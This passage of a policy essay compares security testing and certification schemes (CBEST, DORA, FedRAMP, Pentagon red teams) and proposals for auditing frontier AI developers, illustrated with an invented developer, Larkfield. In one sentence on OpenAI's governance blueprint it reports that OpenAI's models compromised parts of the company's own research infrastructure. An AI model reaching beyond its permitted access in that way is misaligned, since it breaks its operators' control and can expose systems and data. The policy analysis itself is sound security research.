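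The company also writes the software that checks it. An honest engineer could write a check that covers the main list of employee accounts but forget an older list whose accounts still work. The check would pass every day, which might lead people to trust it more than they should. Either an assessor or an attacker might notice the omission.

Even perfect indicators wouldn't show how the company's staff respond to an intruder. FedRAMP tests one small part of this every quarter by checking the email inboxes that companies keep for urgent security messages, and it publishes the results. In July, its public marketplace also began to show "In Remediation" next to certified services that have problems to fix, so buyers can see which ones do (FedRAMP, 2026). A bank's customers, by contrast, never learn what a CBEST test found.

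### The Pentagon: better inspections, too few attackers

The Pentagon used to inspect its networks with the Command Cyber Readiness Inspection. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program*, Charles Wille, an official who helped run the inspections, described a "rigid scoring model with rigid checklists." The department has more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments, so inspectors couldn't visit them all often. Commands could also prepare for a visit and relax afterwards.

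In March 2024, after a nine-month pilot, the department replaced it with the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment, or CORA. Staff at JFHQ-DODIN, the headquarters responsible for defending those networks, studied how attackers get in, gain more access, move between machines and take data out. Assessors now give priority to the defences that would stop those techniques, and they look hardest at machines that outsiders can reach over the internet. They can also change what they check within days or weeks when attackers change their methods (JFHQ-DODIN, 2024).

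CORA still inspects networks rather than attacking them. In 2024, its officials said they aimed to move to automated assessment that runs continuously without defenders noticing. They don't appear to have published figures showing whether networks have become harder to break into.

The attacks come from a separate programme, the Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress ordered and the Pentagon set up in fiscal 2003. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, runs the programme, which sends red teams against military commands, often during large exercises. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, an assessment in fiscal 2020 generally cost $400,000 to $800,000, including the red team, while the exercise around it typically cost $8 million to $18 million. Commanders see the details, and the office publishes a summary in its annual report.

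DOT&E credits much of the improvement to "find-fix-verify", in which its teams find a flaw, help fix it and then independently confirm that the fix works. It reports that some programmes and networks successfully defended themselves for the first time against red teams imitating attackers with limited capabilities. Important missions remained at risk when the teams imitated a state with advanced capabilities.

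DOT&E also found that commands which regularly train under attack are better at keeping their missions going. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the office was judging its own programme and well-run commands may both train more and defend themselves better.

The programme's greatest weakness has been a shortage of attackers. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* reported a "continuing shortfall" of certified red teams in fiscal 2017. The following year, some assessments went ahead without a certified red team, and DOT&E warned that unrealistic tests could leave people with a "false sense of confidence" (C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon’s red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (2019)). In fiscal 2019, DOT&E said the gap between its teams and hostile states was widening. In fiscal 2022, shortages of people and resources still limited tests against teams imitating a state.

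The latest annual report, from March 2026, again recommends more red teams. Its chapter on DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* adds that the cyber test teams need more expertise in cloud systems and in AI-based attack and defence. An exercise against an AI developer would require both kinds of expertise.

The office that reports these shortages has also shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut civilian staff and drop any work that the law doesn't require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO concluded the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight. If the Pentagon can't find enough attackers for its own networks, it would struggle to supply hundreds more for quarterly exercises at AI companies.

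### What runs continuously and what needs a law

| Scheme | Who must take part | Who attacks | How often | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Companies that regulators choose | Accredited firm that the company hires | When regulators ask | Company and regulators; anonymous public summary | Repairs that the regulator tracks |
| DORA tests | The most important financial companies | Outside testers, or sometimes the company's own | At least every three years | Company and authorities | Repair plan; the attestation can still follow |
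| CSPN and BSZ | Nobody, unless a buyer insists | Licensed laboratory that the maker hires | Once per certificate | The public sees passes | No certificate |
| FedRAMP 20x | Cloud services that want this federal certification | Nobody, in the automated checks | Automated checks run repeatedly | Agencies; status is public | Public remediation status |
| Pentagon | Military networks and commands | Military red teams, separately from CORA | Inspections and exercises, chosen by priority | Commanders; public summary | Orders to fix, then sometimes a retest |

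None of these schemes attacks systems continuously. FedRAMP 20x comes closest to running all the time, but its software checks settings and doesn't try to break in. Under CBEST, regulators follow repairs for months after an attack, but the testing doesn't continue during that time. Attacks remain periodic because skilled testers are scarce and attacks on live systems can cause damage. AI agents could ease the shortage, but a bank would still hesitate to let them attack its payment system every day.

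A group of companies could copy many features of these schemes by agreement. It could adopt DORA's 12-week minimum, accredit testers as CBEST does, or fix a number of days as the CSPN does. The powers of financial regulators, which make the bank tests hard to avoid, would be harder to copy. Regulators can select an unwilling company, reject a scope that leaves out its weakest systems, read a report it would prefer to hide, and insist on repairs. They have these powers because a bank needs their permission to operate.

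The American schemes depend on other kinds of power. FedRAMP works because federal agencies are large customers, so a company that doesn't need their business can ignore it. The Pentagon can give orders because it owns the networks. The CSPN and BSZ put the least pressure on companies, since a manufacturer whose customers don't ask for a certificate has little reason to get one.

### Where an AI developer differs from a bank

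The most important difference between banks and AI developers is how much damage a single successful attack does. After a theft, a bank can freeze accounts, replace cards and sometimes recover the money, but once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can't get the copy back. It therefore makes sense to test a bank without giving it a pass or fail, and then let it spend a year on repairs. A developer that spent a year fixing a known route to its weights would be taking a much greater risk.

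Bank tests also draw on long experience of real attacks. CBEST's scenarios focus on probable attacks, and DORA lets a bank base only one of its chosen scenarios on a threat that may be fictional. This works well for banks, which criminals and states have attacked for decades. But there seems to be no public record of a state stealing a leading AI developer's current weights, so testers who relied on past attacks might leave out that kind of theft, which matters most.

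The number of companies also affects how much a regulator can publish. Readers of the CBEST summary can't easily work out which of 13 companies kept passwords in a spreadsheet, because the regulators supervise so many. If a regulator published a similar summary about four or five frontier developers, rivals and spies could often guess which developer a finding was about. The summary would have to be vaguer, so the public would learn less.

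Suitable testers would also be harder to find. Under DORA, an outside firm normally needs at least five references from earlier penetration tests and red team engagements. Many firms have attacked banks, but few are likely to have attacked a large training cluster. A strict rule about relevant experience might leave a developer with only one or two eligible firms, making it hard to change testers regularly.

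In one respect, though, an AI developer is easier to test than a bank. A bank has dozens of important services, and people can disagree about how much damage an intruder could have done to each. There is much less to disagree about when testers steal a dummy copy of a developer's model weights.

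## What would a combined scheme for AI developers look like?

No frontier developer appears to work under a scheme that combines certificates, independent attacks and government exercises, but several published proposals include large parts of one. The proposals differ less on how auditors should work than on who should attack the developer and what should happen if the developer ignores the results.

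### Assurance levels and findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. A company audited at a high level may still be insecure, since auditors at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that its security is terrible. RAND's security levels describe the attacker that the defences should stop. A useful statement therefore needs both scales, as in "SL3 for the weights, audited at AAL-2".

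| Level | Length | What auditors would do | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one AI system, read some internal documents and interview key staff | Feasible now, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Examine several systems and the company's practices, and repeat some of its own tests | Expected by mid-2026, given standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets |
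| AAL-3, high | Several years | Oversee the company continuously, with authority to look into any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify the company's claims in a way designed to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

At the two lower levels, auditors can catch honest mistakes but would be less likely to catch deliberate deception. Nobody can yet do the higher-level audits that could expose a developer hiding a training cluster. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

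They also warn auditors against "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about a whole company from one part of it. For example, a developer might guard its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed. Or an auditor might approve the flagship model without learning that a customised version is in a customer's data centre. The audits they describe cover misuse and misbehaviour of models as well as information security, and most of the testing is of models, so a scheme for company security would have to add attacks on the company.

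For a fast-changing company, the most useful part of the proposal is that each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Automated monitoring, which the proposal recommends alongside periodic and event-triggered reviews, could detect such failures early.

Auditors would also need a cooling-off period before taking a job at a developer, as would developers' staff before becoming auditors. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that no developer own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie their pay to what they find. If OpenAI is paying Cathedral to join its next security sprint, the rule about other business could stop Cathedral from assessing OpenAI independently. Strict independence rules will shrink the pool of testers, which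 is already small.

### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a simple way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its security rules already combine written requirements with testing by attack.

A developer that signs the code must set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every device and place that stores them, check the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and review that access at least every six months. The code's measures also include frequent red teaming, a bug bounty where appropriate, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. Developers can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective.

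An earlier draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version largely lets developers choose their own security goal, so two companies can both comply while preparing for rather different attackers. The code is also weak on outside checks because it calls for independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is insufficient, and few large developers will conclude that it is.

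METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example safety framework that draws mainly on the code (METR, 2025), but it does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could apparently follow the code's language closely and still be poorly protected.

OpenAI combines scheduled reviews with updates triggered by changes to a model, but it does the reviews itself. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. It also assesses its whole framework at least once a year.

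### Proposals in Washington

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, also proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that deploy them, and users to secure the systems they control. Including the hosts is sensible, because a developer's weights are often stored in somebody else's data centre. OpenAI supports its case with the Hugging Face incident, in which its models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The duty would still need a standard that defines "secure", or a regulator and a developer could argue indefinitely about what the word requires.

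The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to a combined scheme. Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. About five much larger companies would also have to retain a licensed organisation for ongoing assessment. If "retain" means that the company chooses and pays the organisation, the bill would keep the conflict of interest that made auditors in Gujarat unreliable.

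The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would instead station federal examiners inside the leading developers, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Federal agencies would first sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which looks optimistic given that the Pentagon took more than five years to finalise CMMC.

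An examiner who works in the developer's offices would hear about a new data centre long before an annual auditor did. But the examiner would also get to know the staff and might start to see things their way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most, partly to prevent this.

Developers have begun a private version of such a scheme. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators with employee-like access work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Among the first things they would assess is what a company's own AI agents can access, which also matters for the security of its model weights. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that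 it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

### January to March: a first certificate

This example uses an invented American developer, Larkfield, and illustrative figures to show how the parts would fit together. Larkfield has 1,500 employees, 60 of whom can access the weights of its best model. Suppose a law lets a regulator set the standard, assign assessors and red teams from a licensed pool, and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

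Eight assessors spend ten weeks checking Larkfield against a standard based on SL3. Larkfield's register lists four sites that store the weights. A scan finds a fifth copy on a server that a research team set up for an experiment and then forgot. Larkfield deletes the copy, and on 20 March the regulator issues a certificate for the weights at the four listed sites. The certificate does not cover training methods, which several hundred employees know.

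| Finding | It holds as long as | Who or what checks |
|---|---|---|
| All copies of the weights are at the four sites | A scan finds no others | Software, daily |
| No employee can copy the weights alone | Two people approve every request and the approval rules stay the same | Software, daily |
| Copying half a terabyte out of the main site takes at least 46 days | The limiting device and the cables stay the same | Assessors, quarterly |
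| Everyone who can reach the weights has passed vetting | The access list matches the vetting list | Software, weekly |
| Defenders remove an intruder within two days | The latest attack confirms it | Red team, monthly |

If a condition fails, only the finding that depends on it lapses. Larkfield can install an ordinary security patch the day it comes out, because no condition specifies a software version. The assessors also read the code of the automated checks.

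By the end of March, the assessors' notes would save a thief months of work. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online tool run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but a database of weaknesses at every leading AI developer would be a more attractive target.

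Larkfield's regulator avoids holding most of this information. The detailed notes stay at Larkfield on a computer with no network connection, and the regulator's staff go there to read them. The regulator's database contains only the severity of each flaw, the deadline and the result of the retest. Investigators might need the full notes after a theft, so the regulator also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that lets them check whether anyone has altered the notes. Larkfield could still destroy the notes, but the rules treat missing notes as a violation.

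A spy could also get in through the outsiders who test and assess security. Thirteen outsiders, including a red team of five, now work on Larkfield's security. If they all had access to the weights, the number of people a spy could bribe would rise from 60 to 73. They don't need that access, because the red team can steal a dummy file and assessors can watch an employee operate the real system.

Outsiders' ordinary accounts need protection too, as Anthropic learned when contractors got into Mythos Preview. At Larkfield, these accounts work only on the company's machines and expire every evening. Such limits are easier to enforce when evaluators work on site, and GovAI lists stronger security controls as one advantage of embedding evaluators.

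### April to June: monthly attacks

Five testers now attack Larkfield for two weeks every month, and AI agents attack a copy of its network every working day. The regulator draws each month's starting point at random from a list that includes a supplier's account, a contractor's laptop and an administrator's password. The regulator also registers each test in advance.

In April the testers start from a contractor's laptop and reach documents about training methods, but not the weights. In May the defenders remove the testers after a day and a half. In June an AI agent discovers that a routine update has given every engineer permission to change the approval rules. The daily check had missed this because it covered the rules but not who could edit them. The finding that no single person can copy the weights lapses that afternoon, and Larkfield gets it back three days later, after a repair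 and a retest.

Defenders who are tested every month may start to assume that every intruder is a tester, which would help a real thief. Larkfield's staff therefore have to treat each intrusion as real until the control group tells them otherwise.

The testers find some of the same flaws as the assessors. This overlap is useful because it helps to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it and check how many marked fish are in the next catch.

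Suppose the assessors found 20 flaws and the testers found 12, six of which the assessors had also found. The testers found 30 percent of the assessors' flaws. If they also found 30 percent of all flaws, there are 40 in total, and 14 remain unknown. This estimate is rough. It will be too high if the two groups look in different places, because they will then find fewer of the same flaws. It also leaves out any flaw that neither group could find.

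Repeating the same work for different authorities is harder to justify. Larkfield also sells in Europe, where the code of practice calls for red teaming, and to businesses that want a SOC 2 report. If European officials accept the American tests, as EU countries accept one another's bank tests, Larkfield can use the same attacks to meet both sets of requirements. Otherwise, its security engineers will spend part of the year answering the same questions again instead of fixing problems.

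### July: a new data centre

In July Larkfield finishes a data centre with 50,000 AI chips and wants to copy its weights there. The certificate covers only four sites, so the regulator has to review the fifth first. If each chip would otherwise earn $3 an hour, leaving them all idle during a six-week review would cost Larkfield $3.6 million a day, or about $151 million in total.

That is a serious objection to the scheme, but most of the delay is avoidable. The assessors can inspect the building while the walls are still open and test the chips as they arrive. If they leave only five days of checks for the end, the cost falls to $18 million. It falls further if Larkfield uses the site in the meantime for models that need less protection.

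A company losing $3.6 million a day will also press the assessors to hurry. Assessors who depend on Larkfield for their next contract would find that pressure hard to resist, which is another reason for the regulator to assign and pay them.

### September and October: a missed deadline

On 4 September the testers copy the dummy weights. They start from a supplier's account and reach the backup service, which can read every file at the main site. Under the rules, Larkfield has three days to block this route and 45 days to fix the flaw permanently.

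Larkfield switches off the backup service the same evening. Two weeks later a training run crashes, the engineers lose four days of work, and a manager switches the service back on. On 19 October the deadline passes with the permanent repair half finished.

Regulators often know about such problems and let them continue. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. Examiners stationed inside AI developers could also find problems without getting them fixed.

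The rules therefore require the regulator to suspend Larkfield's certificate on 20 October, and any customer whose contract requires a certificate can then stop paying. The regulator can also impose a fine, which has to be large enough to deter. Suppose repairing the flaw on time would have meant a 20-day delay to a product that earns $2 million a day. Larkfield would rather pay a $5 million fine than lose $40 million.

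Thieves can also learn from a public suspension that Larkfield has an unrepaired flaw. An examiner therefore watches Larkfield switch off the backup service again before the regulator publishes the notice, which doesn't mention backups. A spy would still learn that it is a good time to look for weaknesses. The regulator could keep the suspension secret until the repair is complete, but customers would then be relying on a certificate that the regulator knows to be wrong. Delaying the notice by a few days, so that Larkfield can close the route, seems a fair compromise.

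### November: the government exercise

A hundred people from American intelligence agencies have been attacking Larkfield since September, in a yearly version of the exercises that Nevo proposed. In mid-November they gain access to its model weights through a flaw that they refuse to describe.

The agencies' break-in doesn't contradict the certificate, which claims only SL3 and so doesn't promise to stop a state. It would contradict the certificate if they had got in with an ordinary phishing message. The regulator therefore needs to know whether a criminal group could have used the same route. The agencies can answer that without revealing their methods, and in this case they answer no.

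Six Larkfield employees with security clearances learn slightly more. They have to persuade the company's engineers to replace an expensive component without telling them why, and the engineers may choose a replacement with the same flaw.

A government that isn't ready for exercises could start with smaller steps. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the NSA offer developers and data centres voluntary help with detecting threats. It also recommends that agencies and industry run a small pilot to test how feasible and expensive advanced security measures are. Real cost figures would help, because much of the debate relies on guesses.

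### What everyone learns

| Event | The public | Customers | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certificate | Level, date and what the certificate covers | Also a summary of the findings | The full report, read at Larkfield |
| Monthly attacks | How many tests reached the dummy weights, published three months late | Also how long repairs took | Every result within a day |
| New data centre | That the certificate now covers five sites | Whether their data will move there | The review, before the weights arrive |
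| Missed deadline | "Suspended" | Also how serious the flaw is | The route and the repair plan |
| Government exercise | That it took place | That it took place | Whether criminals could have used the route |

This is much more than outsiders learn about real developers. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether AI companies follow their own security commitments. The coalition wants independent audits to be mandatory.

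But the public couldn't check the reports behind the table, so it would still have to trust the regulator. People who think the regulator is too close to the industry would gain little from the scheme. Publishing the number of successful attacks helps somewhat, since a regulator that reported no break-ins at any developer for years would look suspicious. Publishing late keeps thieves from using the numbers to find out which developer is currently weak.

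### What the year costs

At $10,000 for each week of a specialist's work, the scheme would cost about $15 million in its first year.

| Item | Effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 8 people for 10 weeks | $0.8 million |
| Attacks by people, April to December | 5 people for 2 weeks a month | $0.9 million |
| Review of the new data centre | 6 people for 5 weeks | $0.3 million |
| Government exercise | 100 people for 13 weeks | $13 million |

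These figures exclude the AI agents, Larkfield's own staff and the repairs, which could easily cost more than the testing. Even so, six weeks of delay at the data centre would cost ten times as much as all the items in the table. Without the government exercise, the total is $2 million, which is less than 1 percent of yearly AI spending for a company at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold.

The shortage of testers would also be worst in the government exercises. Attacking five developers every month would take about 13 full-time testers, allowing for holidays. There are probably a few dozen good private testers and assessors, although many already have contracts with the companies they would be assessing. An annual government exercise at each developer would take the equivalent of about 125 specialists working all year, and the agencies would have to take most of them away from other work.

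### The case for using one method

The best argument for relying on attacks alone is that developers may be limited by how fast they can repair flaws, not by how many they find. If Larkfield's engineers can repair eight flaws a month and the attacks find ten, an audit mainly adds to the backlog. Using both methods could also leave some systems unchecked, because assessors and testers might each skip a system they expect the other to cover. After a bad attack result, the company could use its certificate as an excuse.

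Certification alone also has advantages. It can't crash a paid service, it needs no expert attackers, and it covers buildings and chips that most testers would never examine. A small developer with a few careful employees and one rented cluster might get most of the benefit of a combined scheme from a good yearly inspection.

The exposure formula roughly shows what the second method adds. With the same illustrative detection rates as before, and assuming the two methods miss flaws independently, flaws would stay undetected for the following average times.

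| Flaw | Yearly inspection alone | Monthly attacks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 7.3 months | 2.8 months | 2.3 months |
| Structural flaw | 18 months | 49.5 months | 13.3 months |

Dropping the inspection matters little for a developer that worries mainly about misconfigurations, but it would be a serious loss for Larkfield, where a structural flaw in the new data centre would stay undetected for about four years on average instead of 13 months. The argument about repairs does little to reduce that loss, because Larkfield can fix the most serious flaws first only if someone has found them.

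A regulator that can afford only one method at first might reasonably start with attacks, since a competent team could begin within weeks and nobody has yet written a complete standard. The regulator would still need to publish requirements for buildings and chips early, because developers can choose these long before the first tester arrives, as Larkfield did with the chips for its July data centre.
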